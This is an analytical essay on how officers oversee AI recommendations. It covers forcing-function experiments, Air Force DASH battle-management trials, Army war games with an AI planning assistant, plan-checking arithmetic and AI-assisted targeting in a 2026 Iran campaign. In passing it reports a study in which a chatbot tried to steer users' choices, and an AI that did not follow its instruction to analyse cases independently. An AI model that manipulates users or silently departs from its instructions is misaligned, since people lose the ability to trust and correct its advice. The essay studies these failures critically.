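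## Making the officer think first: experiments with forced checks

An officer can have accurate figures on the screen and still accept a recommendation without considering them. A cognitive forcing function is a step in a procedure that makes people think before they can go on. It changes how a person receives the model's advice without changing the model. Doctors used such steps before AI researchers took an interest in them, for example by requiring a doctor to rule out a second illness before settling on the first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports that studies in medicine suggest these steps improve diagnosis more than lessons about bias do.

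### Why an independent first answer is useful

Four kinds of check could suit military staffs:

- **Answering first.** The officer records an identification or a rough plan before seeing the machine's.
- **Waiting.** The system holds its recommendation back for a short time, during which the officer may form a view.
- **Asking what would make the advice wrong.** Researchers also call this adversarial questioning. The officer names a fact on which the recommendation depends, such as the age of a photograph, and so knows what to check.
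- **Listing alternatives.** The officer names something else the vehicle could be, or another way to cross the river, so that the machine's answer has a competitor.

The argument for having officers answer before they see the machine's recommendation depends on the two judgments being independent. Suppose an officer correctly identifies 70% of vehicles as hostile or harmless, the machine correctly identifies 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated.

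| Of 100 vehicles | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 63 | 7 |
| Officer wrong | 27 | 3 |

The officer and the machine agree on 66 vehicles and are right about 63 of them, or 95%. The 34 they disagree on are the ones worth a second look. But an officer who sees the machine's answer first may repeat it, and then their agreement is very weak evidence that the answer is right. The same is true of agreement among AI systems that share a fault.

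The table also shows that the method can do worse than always deferring to the machine. The machine is right in 27 of the 34 disagreements, so an officer who takes a second look must settle more than 27 of them correctly to beat one who always defers. An officer who keeps the first answer in a random half of the disagreements classifies about 80 vehicles correctly, ten fewer than the machine alone.

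### The first experiment, on carbohydrates

Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 members of the public to look at photographs of meals, pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI got the ingredient wrong in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing it. The table gives the results for picking out the ingredient.

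| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forced check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The checks clearly made people accept wrong advice less often, but people without any AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong. The three checks did not differ measurably, so the experiment doesn't show whether answering first works better than waiting.

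Overall accuracy hardly changed. If a quarter of the advice was wrong, the first two rows imply that right answers fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. This five-point fall is calculated from rounded averages, so the true fall could be smaller or larger. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise describes the experiment as showing that forcing also reduces reliance on correct advice. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, the same gain on wrong advice and loss on correct advice would lower overall accuracy by nearly four percentage points.

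Participants rated the systems with checks as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though chance could explain those two differences. Participants who liked and trusted their system most tended to do worst when it was wrong.

The benefit also depended on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People high and low in this trait gained about equally from the checks when picking out the ingredient. On the harder task of also finding the best replacement, right answers after wrong advice rose from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait. Among the rest they rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2026 paper, proposes fitting the support to the person for this reason. An armed force can't choose its watch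 officers for this trait, but it could use an exercise to find out which officers do better with a check.

### The cyber-intelligence experiment

The most direct military test comes from a doctoral dissertation on intelligence work in cyber operations. With 156 participants, it compared a control condition with three aids: adversarial questioning, generating alternative scenarios, and help with reasoning about probabilities. The 4 × 3 × 2 design crossed these four conditions with three sources of intelligence (intercepted signals, imagery and open sources) and two levels of ambiguity.

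Adversarial questioning worked best. It raised decision accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control condition and helped most when the evidence was ambiguous. The other two aids probably raised accuracy by six or seven points. If scores varied about equally in every group, only gains of about that size fit both the 13-point gap and the dissertation's overall test of the four conditions.

This result comes from a single dissertation and needs repeating before an army builds a course on it. The published statistics imply about 39 people per condition, so the 95% confidence interval for the 13-point gain runs from roughly 8 to 18 points. The gain is also 1.3 times the typical spread between individuals, which is very large for this field. Buçinca and colleagues' checks produced an effect about half that size on the meals where the AI was wrong, and almost none overall.

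The accuracy figure also does not distinguish between accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice. It does not measure time either, and an analyst who questions every recommendation may get through fewer of them.

The dissertation also describes 50 exercises in which one team attacked and another defended. Analysts alone detected 46% of the attacks, the AI alone 39%, and the two together 71%. If the analysts and the AI had worked separately and a warning from either had counted, they would have caught about 67%. Most of the gain could therefore have come from having two separate judgments, which is also the argument for having officers answer before they see the AI's recommendation.

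### Doctors who answered first

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 American doctors worked through written cases based on real patients. One group consulted a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. The other wrote down a diagnosis and next steps before seeing the AI's. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the first group scored about nine points higher.

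Sticking to a first answer may explain some of that gap, but the doctors often changed theirs. After seeing the AI's view, those who had answered first improved their score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The AI alone did at least as well as either group, so the trial mainly tested whether doctors take good advice and provided little evidence on whether they catch bad advice.

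Everett and colleagues also noticed that the doctors' answers seemed to influence the AI's. The AI was instructed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. If a model has access to an officer's draft, it may repeat the officer's view, and the officer may mistake this for independent confirmation. A staff that wants two separate opinions should store the officer's answer where the model cannot access it.

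In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of bad advice on 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, who classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests. During the session its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero.

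Answering first did not help overall, and it seems to have hurt in the last ten recordings, where the AI was always wrong and every wrong answer therefore agreed with it. On those recordings, physicians who answered first ended up right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The unaided answers of those who answered first were about as accurate as at the beginning, but they had lost confidence in them and abandoned many that were right. The usual objection to answering first is that people will defend their first answer, but the opposite happened here. Perhaps the advertised 96% persuaded these physicians that they were getting worse, rather than the AI.

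Only six of the 48 said afterwards that they had noticed the AI deteriorating. Recording first answers could help an organisation notice a deterioration that individuals miss. For the officer and machine in the table above, a fall in the machine's accuracy from 90% to 50% would raise the rate of disagreement from 34% to 50%. A headquarters that pooled a few hundred decisions would see this rise without knowing any of the correct answers. It would still have to find out whether the machine had got worse, the officers had got worse, or the enemy had changed its camouflage.

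Other results are mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments from 2025, with 264 and 210 people, in which a deliberately incomplete explanation reduced reliance on wrong suggestions for finding shortest paths and correcting spelling. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. It reports that three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on those judgments.

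For that kind of decision, removing the recommendation may work better than adding a check. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an earlier experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between sending medical help and calling the police. When a biased AI flagged a feature of the case without recommending an action, people kept to their own unbiased decisions. A targeting system could similarly report "heat source, tracked vehicle, image two hours old" without recommending a strike.

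Some AI tools leave the conclusion to the user. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) randomly gave some of 30 participants a tool that searched and summarised texts and picked out names. Under time pressure, those with the tool wrote clearly better assessments than the control group. Because the tool offered no verdict, nobody had to force its users to think first.

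### Questioning a plan

An officer can write down "hostile" in a second, but writing a rival plan for a river crossing takes much longer, so a question about the machine's plan may be more practical. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested two such questions on 214 people who reviewed AI-made plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

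One group had to pick a step in the AI's plan and say what the AI must have assumed in proposing it. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, and a fourth did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty plans less often than people who answered the "what if" question, but neither group's acceptance rate differed reliably from that of the group without a check. Participants still thought the "what if" question was more helpful.

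The paper's adjusted analysis appears to contradict this, because the assumptions group has the lowest accuracy in it. But it puts all four groups in exactly the opposite order from the raw results, and it makes the tasks with errors look easier, although people did worse on them. The likeliest explanation is that the statistical model predicted wrong verdicts and the paper labelled them as right ones. The raw data would show whether that happened. If it did, looking for assumptions more than halved the odds of a wrong verdict compared with no check, which would be good evidence for the method.

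*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) had people work through a decision in several steps, with AI advice at each. They relied less on wrong advice, but also became less confident and less willing to accept the final recommendation. People who judged the intermediate advice well largely avoided these drawbacks. Officers who check a plan step by step therefore need to be able to assess each step.

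A busy staff that needs alternatives will ask the machine for them. An article published by the CIA (2026) warns that generative models create many convincing but wrong hypotheses. Five machine-made courses of action may all rest on the assumption that the same bridge is standing. If officers sketch at least one option before opening the system, the list will include an option the model did not supply.

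### When a check becomes a box to tick

An officer can enter "Checked for alternatives: yes" without thinking. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no clear benefit from requiring a written answer, which looks harder to fake. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. Those given no help went along with its steering 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, not reliably different from either of the others. With about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm from the writing.

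Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message, even though some were resisting the manipulation. A commander who judged a check by how many problems officers reported might therefore drop a check that worked.

Forced checks lose their effect with repetition. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, notes that some researchers have found that forcing worsens automation bias, and mentions physicians' fatigue with constant alerts. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people disregarded warnings much more when they interrupted another task than when they came at a quieter moment. On the Vincennes, the captain might have dismissed a compulsory question during the gun battle as one more interruption.

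Even willing professionals skip steps. In Everett and colleagues' trial, six of the 43 doctors who were supposed to answer first did not always follow the procedure, although a facilitator was available to help. Planting errors in the machine's recommendations is one way to test whether a check still has any effect. If officers who complete the form accept as many of these errors as officers who don't, the form is not helping them catch mistakes.

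### How much time each decision allows

Answering first added 57 to 92 seconds to medical cases that took about ten and a half minutes. The added time depends on whether doctors who ignored the procedure are counted. This delay would be trivial in planning, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute in total. The matches below are based on the time available and the experiments above. They are suggestions for trials, since none of those experiments used a working headquarters or an air-defence crew.

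| | Deliberate planning (hours or days) | Dynamic targeting, meaning targets found during an operation (minutes to hours) | Air defence (seconds to a few minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Staff sketch a plan before opening the machine's | An analyst labels the image before seeing the machine's label | Rarely, and only by a crew member who cannot see the advice |
| Wait | Little use, since the staff already has time | Only if the target is unlikely to move | No |
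| Ask what would make it wrong | For every step on which the plan depends | One question, such as the age of the image | One fixed reading, such as whether the aircraft is climbing |
| List alternatives | At least one that people wrote | "What else could this be?" | Worked out before the watch begins |

In air defence, most of the thinking has to happen beforehand. A crew can decide that nobody passes on an altitude without reading it from their own console, and practise until that takes a second or two. *Bias Vs. Bots* proposes similar training for officers, with checks built into the decisions they make in a fictional operation where the enemy distorts the information. The paper describes the course design but gives no results.

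Some tasks should have no forced checks. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the correct angle, and a pilot who tries to help makes a crash more likely. The Navy can be confident of this because the task is narrow and its outcome is obvious within seconds. A commander who wants to drop the checks on a targeting system would need a comparable record of that system's performance in the conditions where it is now used.

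## Judging machine-made plans in air-battle and staff exercises

A single battle is poor evidence of how good the plan was, whereas a catapult launch succeeds or fails within seconds. Pfaff (2026) points out in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, that even a successful plan may have rested on spurious correlations.

Suppose one system's plans succeed 70% of the time and another's succeed 50% of the time. If a force tries one plan from each, there is only a 35% chance that the better system's plan succeeds and the other fails. Half the time both plans have the same result, and the remaining 15% of the time the worse system looks better. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the force would need to test about 93 plans from each system in similar conditions. No commander can run that many tests, so most evidence about machine-made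 plans comes from exercises in which people grade the plans without carrying them out.

### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams had about two weeks to build tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. Each experiment covered one small part of the job. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

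The first experiment, in April, was about which actions against a target or other object are possible, permitted and desirable. According to ExecutiveGov, crews worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new tools. The Air Force reported that crews worked seven times as fast with the new tools and made no more mistakes. But they always used the new tools second, so practice may explain some of the gain.

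DASH 2, in July, involved choosing the best available weapon for a target. DASH 3, in September, involved planning whole courses of action, such as a route for a bomber together with the tankers, jammers and reconnaissance it would need. Six companies and one Air Force team built tools for each.

| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
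| AI tools | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| People's options judged valid | No figure, but error rates similar to the software's | 48% |
| AI options judged valid | About 70% for one company | 97% for the best tool |

The DASH 3 figures come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account. The number of options reported for DASH 2 varies by source. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem instead of ten.

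### Why the reports of plan quality differ

In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the project, told reporters that the DASH 2 options "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle. In Claude's example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without considering the cloudy weather. Yet Henley had reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people.

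A tool can match human accuracy and still produce many options that nobody should use, as happens when three in ten of its options are invalid and people make just as many mistakes. The company whose options were 70% valid would have exceeded 90% by correcting one algorithm, so a single fault probably caused most of its errors.

The 97% for DASH 3 comes from a different task and is the score of the best of seven tools, so it does not show that the software improved by 27 points in two months. Picking the best result also tends to overstate how good that tool is. If all seven tools had a true rate of 90% valid plans and each produced 30 plans, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one scored 97% or better by luck.

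DASH 3 was also a weak test of the kind of mistake Claude described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people announced its effects, such as a closed airfield.

The human score of 48% should be read just as cautiously. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of background, and the people forgot some of it. The company with the best tool had tidied every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. An experienced staff working with familiar data would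 probably have scored higher than 48%, and the tool might have done worse with unprepared data.

Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports who in the Air Force graded the plans, how many they graded, or whether they knew which ones came from a machine. "Viable and tactically valid" is also a fairly low standard, because a plan can meet it and still be worse than one the staff never considered.

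### Whether the operators caught the bad plans

The final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared people working alone with people using the tools, and the organisers measured quality as well as speed. However, the validity figures in Henley's account are for the software's recommendations, not for the options that people chose with its help. They therefore do not show whether battle managers rejected the invalid recommendations, which is what matters for training.

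No one could have read all six thousand options in an hour, at 0.6 seconds each. The tools therefore ranked them, and the battle manager's choice depended heavily on what appeared near the top. If a tool does not account for the clouds, all its top options may rely on infrared sensors, and a manager who picks the best-looking one will still get a weapon that cannot detect the target.

One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools after finding that some outputs were "about 80% solutions". Treating a draft this way is sensible if the person can supply the missing 20%. Finding a fault is often easier than writing a plan, but an operator who knows little about electronic warfare may not notice that the plan includes the wrong jammer.

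In May 2026 the Air Force linked the steps from the three DASH experiments in a larger experiment called MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes operators acting as evaluators who looked for weaknesses in the software's logic while developers sat behind them, which is useful practice in questioning a machine. One captain said a task that had taken the team almost an hour a week earlier was now so quick that they could do five or six.

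Linking the steps makes errors in the final plan more likely and harder to find. If each of three steps is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the chain is right 73% of the time. At 97% per step, it is right 91% of the time. A wrong weapon chosen in the second step can look reasonable by the end because the third step matches suitable aircraft and tankers to it.

In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that decisions were faster but did not say what share of the plans were valid. The Air Force was still analysing the data at the time. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* does not give that share for a later DASH either. Ohlund wants future experiments to include problems with no perfect answer, which would be more realistic but would make it harder for graders to agree on which plans were good.

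### What staffs accepted and missed in war games

Army staff exercises provide less data than DASH but more detail about how people reacted to a bad plan. *Centaur in Training*, by Barry and Wilcox, describes a week-long war game in May 2025 run by US Army North, the headquarters that would command Army forces defending the American homeland. Its staff used Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI, on a classified network.

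Donovan performed poorly at some of the most basic parts of planning. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) report in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that when officers asked for movement times, it predicted a likely answer instead of calculating one. It could not reason properly about geography, and it lost track of earlier work unless users managed its memory. Its performance did not improve afterwards because the contract covered the licences but not further development.

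A second game, on 18 July 2025, shows how such a fault can survive a staff's review. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), an article in Military Strategy Magazine, describes a team of staff officers on a course on Pacific operations. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using Donovan, and the team asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but required resources the team did not have.

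The players noticed this about 30 minutes into the game. Even then, one of them answered, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe the team's later thinking stayed too close to the first plan. The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

The team eventually caught the error, so the episode shows slow correction as well as automation bias. A list of the available ships, aircraft and supplies might have exposed the problem before play began. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal and do not report how often teams without AI overlooked similar limits, so the game cannot show how much of the delay was due to Donovan.

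In their other case, on 1 July, new Army strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack with help from Donovan. They rejected the aggressive tone of its first recommendation and wrote a milder policy. But none of them considered Taiwan, and Donovan's output did not mention it. AI may not have caused this omission, because, according to the exercise leader, students had been leaving Taiwan out ever since it became less prominent in the news.

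Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent. They therefore argue against handing staff work to autonomous systems or, as Hill and Blair imagine, making commanders the agents of machines they cannot understand. The Taiwan case is poor support for such a broad claim because the AI failed to mention a familiar connection. Many texts link China, the United States and Taiwan. In the July Pacific game, Donovan ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models calculate much better and can run a program instead of guessing, so officers who memorised Donovan's faults might look for the wrong ones in its successor.

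### Who asks the machine for help

Officers may turn to AI mostly where they are least able to check it. At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College in 2024–25, a small number of students had access to a language model in four of five planning exercises. Chapa and Cantu (2025) report in *Human-Machine Planning* that students used it more outside their own specialities. An artillery officer was much keener to consult it when playing a logistics or information planner than when planning artillery.

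A novice learns more from a general answer than an expert does, but a logistics planner with an artillery background is unlikely to notice that the machine's plan omits refueling for a column. A logistics specialist would notice the omission but may never open the tool. In the largest exercise, where more students worked in their own fields, they often found the tool's answers redundant.

Students used the model mainly to analyse the mission at the start, and less to develop and compare plans. Chapa and Cantu recommend fixed points at which the team must consult it. This would increase use but would not by itself improve scrutiny. A specialist could improve scrutiny by checking every machine-made part of the plan, including parts that someone else requested. The college judged the exercises by surveys and usage records, not by the quality of the plans, so its experience cannot be used to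 tell which arrangement works better.

### Why a good record and experience are not enough

Pfaff argues that neither a planning system's past accuracy nor its plan's agreement with a commander's experience is sufficient reason to trust the system.

A machine's past accuracy is a better guide to its identifications, which people can check, than to its plans. A good record can also make people less attentive. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a short companion piece, Pfaff cites an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable.

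Judging plans by whether they agree with experience has a different weakness. If officers approve only plans that resemble their own, the machine cannot correct their biases or show them opportunities they have missed. The strategists who forgot Taiwan would have seen nothing wrong with a machine-made policy that also left it out.

Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer that more data can help to find, while a mystery has no objectively correct answer. Pfaff treats enemy intentions and future courses of action as mysteries, but most plans also contain puzzles. Whether a bridge can carry a tank is a puzzle, for example, while whether the enemy commander will risk sending tanks over it is closer to a mystery. A system's record is good evidence of how far to trust its answers to puzzles, so a staff can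 divide a plan into parts and trust some more than others.

### Three measures of fit, applied to one plan

Pfaff wants commanders to ask how well the whole team of people and machines fits the situation. The following example illustrates the three parts of this question. A system recommends that a battalion with 200 vehicles drive 160 kilometres tonight and block a mountain pass, where the system predicts an enemy column will arrive at 06:00. The battalion leaves at 20:00, drives for four hours, spends two hours preparing its positions and is ready at 02:00.

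| Measure | What it assesses | A problem the staff might find |
|---|---|---|
| Representational fit | Whether the system finds the relevant information and presents it accurately and clearly, at a reasonable cost in time and attention | The screen shows the enemy column's position but not that the report is nine hours old |
| Inferential fit | Whether people and machine arrive at explanations that are plausible, coherent and suited to the situation | The system expects the enemy at the pass because it went that way twice before, but floods had closed the valley road both times |
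| Adaptive fit | Whether the output supports timely decisions, and whether people and machine revise their view when new information arrives | Scouts report that the column has stopped, but the battalion still drives to the pass |

The measures apply to the whole team, so a poor display need not ruin the plan. If an intelligence officer routinely asks how old each report is, the team may still have a good picture of the enemy. Even an excellent model fits badly if nobody has time to read its output. Pfaff wants staffs to assess all three measures in every round of decisions and watch for signs that their understanding no longer matches events.

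The measures still have some of the problems that Pfaff identifies. Whoever decides whether an explanation is plausible will probably rely partly on experience, and judging whether a team adapts well also requires looking at how its past decisions turned out. Pfaff presents the framework as a complement to records and experience, and it is more useful for showing where to look for problems than for providing a new reason to trust a plan.

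### Whether staffs can measure and teach fit

Representational fit is probably the easiest to measure. In an exercise, the instructor knows where every unit is and can ask officers to state the enemy's position and the age of the report. For adaptive fit, the instructor can record how many minutes pass between the scouts' report and the staff's decision to change or keep the plan. A staff that abandons its plan after every false report is also adapting badly, so the instructor cannot judge adaptive fit by speed alone.

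Inferential fit is harder to judge because experts may disagree about what is plausible. Suppose two instructors rate the reasoning behind 50 plans, and each calls 80% of them sound. If they assigned those ratings at random, they would still agree on about 34 plans. If they agreed on 35, their ratings would be almost useless for grading officers. Instructors can partly avoid this problem by building a flaw into the scenario, as with the flooded valley road, and recording whether anyone finds it.

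Instructors can therefore turn each row of the table into a seeded error, so that officers can practise finding each kind of problem. The measures can be taught to that extent, but a trial would still have to test whether staffs with better scores choose better plans.

Wilcox and Metcalf similarly advise officers to "break models in training" before using them for real planning. They also want officers to stop using the machine whenever they no longer understand the plan, because a person will have to brief it and answer for it. An instructor can check an officer's understanding without grading the plan, by closing the software and asking the officer to explain what each unit is doing and why.

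### Questions to ask before the plan arrives

CSET's advice to ask about a system's scope and data is most useful before officers have a plan in front of them that they might become attached to. For the drive to the pass, questions about scope would include:

- Did the developers build and test the system for road movements, or only for summarising documents?
- Does it calculate travel times, or produce likely-looking ones?
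- Have testers tried it with columns of this size, in mountains and at night?

Donovan would have failed the second question. Questions about data would cover the age of the map, the source of the enemy's position and whether the system has data on how much fuel the vehicles have. The staff should also ask who prepared the data. The best tool in DASH 3 used data that its developers had carefully cleaned, so a headquarters that enters its own untidy spreadsheets should not expect the same results.

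Good answers only make a system a reasonable source of plans. They do not show that tonight's plan is sound.

### Testing a plan without knowing how the machine made it

A staff can check the plan's arithmetic without seeing the machine's reasoning. The plan assumes a speed of 40 kilometres an hour, but 25 may be more realistic if the battalion has to drive without headlights. The travel time also covers only the first vehicle. With 100 metres between vehicles, the column is about 20 kilometres long, so the last vehicle arrives well after the first.

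Suppose also that the vehicles have enough fuel for 220 kilometres. They need enough for 260, with 160 for the drive and a reserve of 100 for the fight, so they will have to refuel on the way.

| | Machine's plan | Staff's check |
|---|---|---|
| First vehicle drives 160 km | 4 hours | 6 hours 24 minutes |
| Rest of the column arrives | Not counted | 48 minutes |
| Refuelling | Not counted | 1 hour 30 minutes |
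| Preparing positions | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Ready at | 02:00 | 06:42 |

Under the plan, the battalion would be ready 42 minutes after the enemy arrived. Blocking the pass may still be a good idea, so the staff should try to repair the plan before rejecting it. If the vehicles refuel before leaving, the battalion will be ready at 05:12, 48 minutes before the enemy arrives.

The staff next varies the assumptions to see which ones the plan depends on. Excluding refuelling, the column has eight hours for the drive. It must cover the equivalent of 180 kilometres before the last vehicle arrives, so it must average at least 22.5 kilometres an hour. That is only 10% below the expected speed, so one broken-down truck on a narrow road could make the battalion late. Leaving at 18:00 would lower the required speed to 18 kilometres an hour. The staff now knows that the plan needs an earlier start or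 a faster road, which is more useful than knowing whether the machine was right.

Finally, someone should play the enemy, who might not go to the pass. The staff can compare the machine's plan with a simple alternative, such as splitting the battalion between the pass and the valley. The percentages below are the staff's rough estimates of the chance of stopping the column.

| | Enemy uses the pass | Enemy uses the valley |
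|---|---|---|
| Whole battalion at the pass | 80% | 20% |
| Battalion split between the two | 60% | 55% |

The machine's plan is better than the split if the chance that the enemy uses the pass is more than about 64%. If the staff puts that chance at 70%, the plan has a 62% chance of success, compared with 58.5% for the split. But if an enemy drone sees the whole battalion heading for the pass, the enemy can choose the valley, and the plan's chance of success falls to 20%, far below the split's. The estimates are guesses, but the staff can see from them that hiding the move matters more than a small improvement in its timing.

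The person playing the enemy should preferably not have helped write the plan. A language model can also play the enemy. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College that used language models to war-game courses of action. But if the same model writes the plan and plays the enemy, it may overlook the same terrain feature, such as a valley, both times.

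Officers can also reduce guesswork by telling the model where to get its numbers. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes another military-education war game in which students had two hours of training on writing instructions and overriding the model. They learned, for example, to tell it to use set tables when estimating the chance that a missile destroys its target. Someone still has to check a few results against the tables, because the model may not follow the instruction.

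These checks take time, and a headquarters can free up some of that time by using AI for other work. A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division did this during a realistic exercise in April 2026. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, decided against using language models to develop courses of action because they "don't really understand three-dimensional space", according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). The staff wrote the plans themselves and used AI to analyse the mission and draft orders. They could issue a first warning order in under half an hour and spent more time on war-gaming.

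Battalions received their defensive orders 72 hours early, rehearsed them and held against the opposing force. Bell did not compare the brigade with one that worked without AI, so the exercise is better evidence that the tools saved time than that the extra war-gaming improved the plans.

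## AI targeting at campaign speed: the Iran war and the rules on training

The brigade from the 101st Airborne used the time that AI saved for more war-gaming, but an armed force can also use it to strike more targets. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). On the first morning, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Journalists and investigators have not established whether AI contributed to the strike.

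### What Maven gives a commander

Maven, which runs on Palantir software, combines surveillance, intelligence and other data in one program. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes users planning strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

Accounts differ on how much the software does to choose targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's language model Claude did not directly create targets but was used with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Both could describe the same work if analysts turned the points of interest into targets, but they suggest very different amounts were left for people to decide.

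Emelia Probasco of CSET reported in 2024 that about 20 people at the XVIII Airborne Corps, the Army headquarters above the 101st Airborne, could use Maven to do targeting work that took some 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is the best-known figure for the labour Maven saves, but it compares output and does not show which staff made more mistakes.

It does show how much labour has been removed. If 2,000 people each worked 12 hours on 1,000 targets, they would put 24 hours of work into each target. Twenty people working the same hours would put in about 14 minutes. Much of the old labour presumably went into finding files and copying coordinates between systems, and no judgement is lost when software takes that over. But even if the 20 people did nothing except check targets, they would have as much time for it as the larger staff only if that staff spent no more than 1%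 of its hours checking.

### One target every 86 seconds

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. The number of people who reviewed the Iranian targets is not public. Twenty reviewers each working a 12-hour shift would have about 14 minutes per target, or about 7 minutes each if two people had to check every target separately. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review such material is "exceedingly small".

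However, staff can review targets before the day of a strike, and they had the most time to prepare for the opening day, which was the fastest of the campaign. Officials had been developing potential Iranian targets for several years, though they reportedly added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on The Washington Post. With 30 days' notice, the same 20 reviewers would have had about seven hours for each of the first 1,000 targets.

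Over the rest of the month, the pace fell to roughly 410 targets a day, which would give those reviewers about 35 minutes per target. Targets found during the war had no such preparation, so some may have received only 35 minutes of attention.

Reviewers could also divide their time unequally. If they spent 8 minutes on each of 900 straightforward targets and 72 minutes on each of the 100 most doubtful, they would still finish in 240 hours. That works only if they have a reliable way to identify the doubtful targets, such as a warning that the intelligence is old or that civilians may be nearby.

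Speed can increase the number of mistakes even when accuracy improves. A force that strikes 100 targets a day and misidentifies 2% of them makes two wrong strikes a day. If new software halves the error rate but lets the force strike 1,000 targets a day, the force makes ten wrong strikes a day. One outdated database can supply many targets, so the mistakes may also be related.

### The strike on the school

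The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Air Force Times, Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media.

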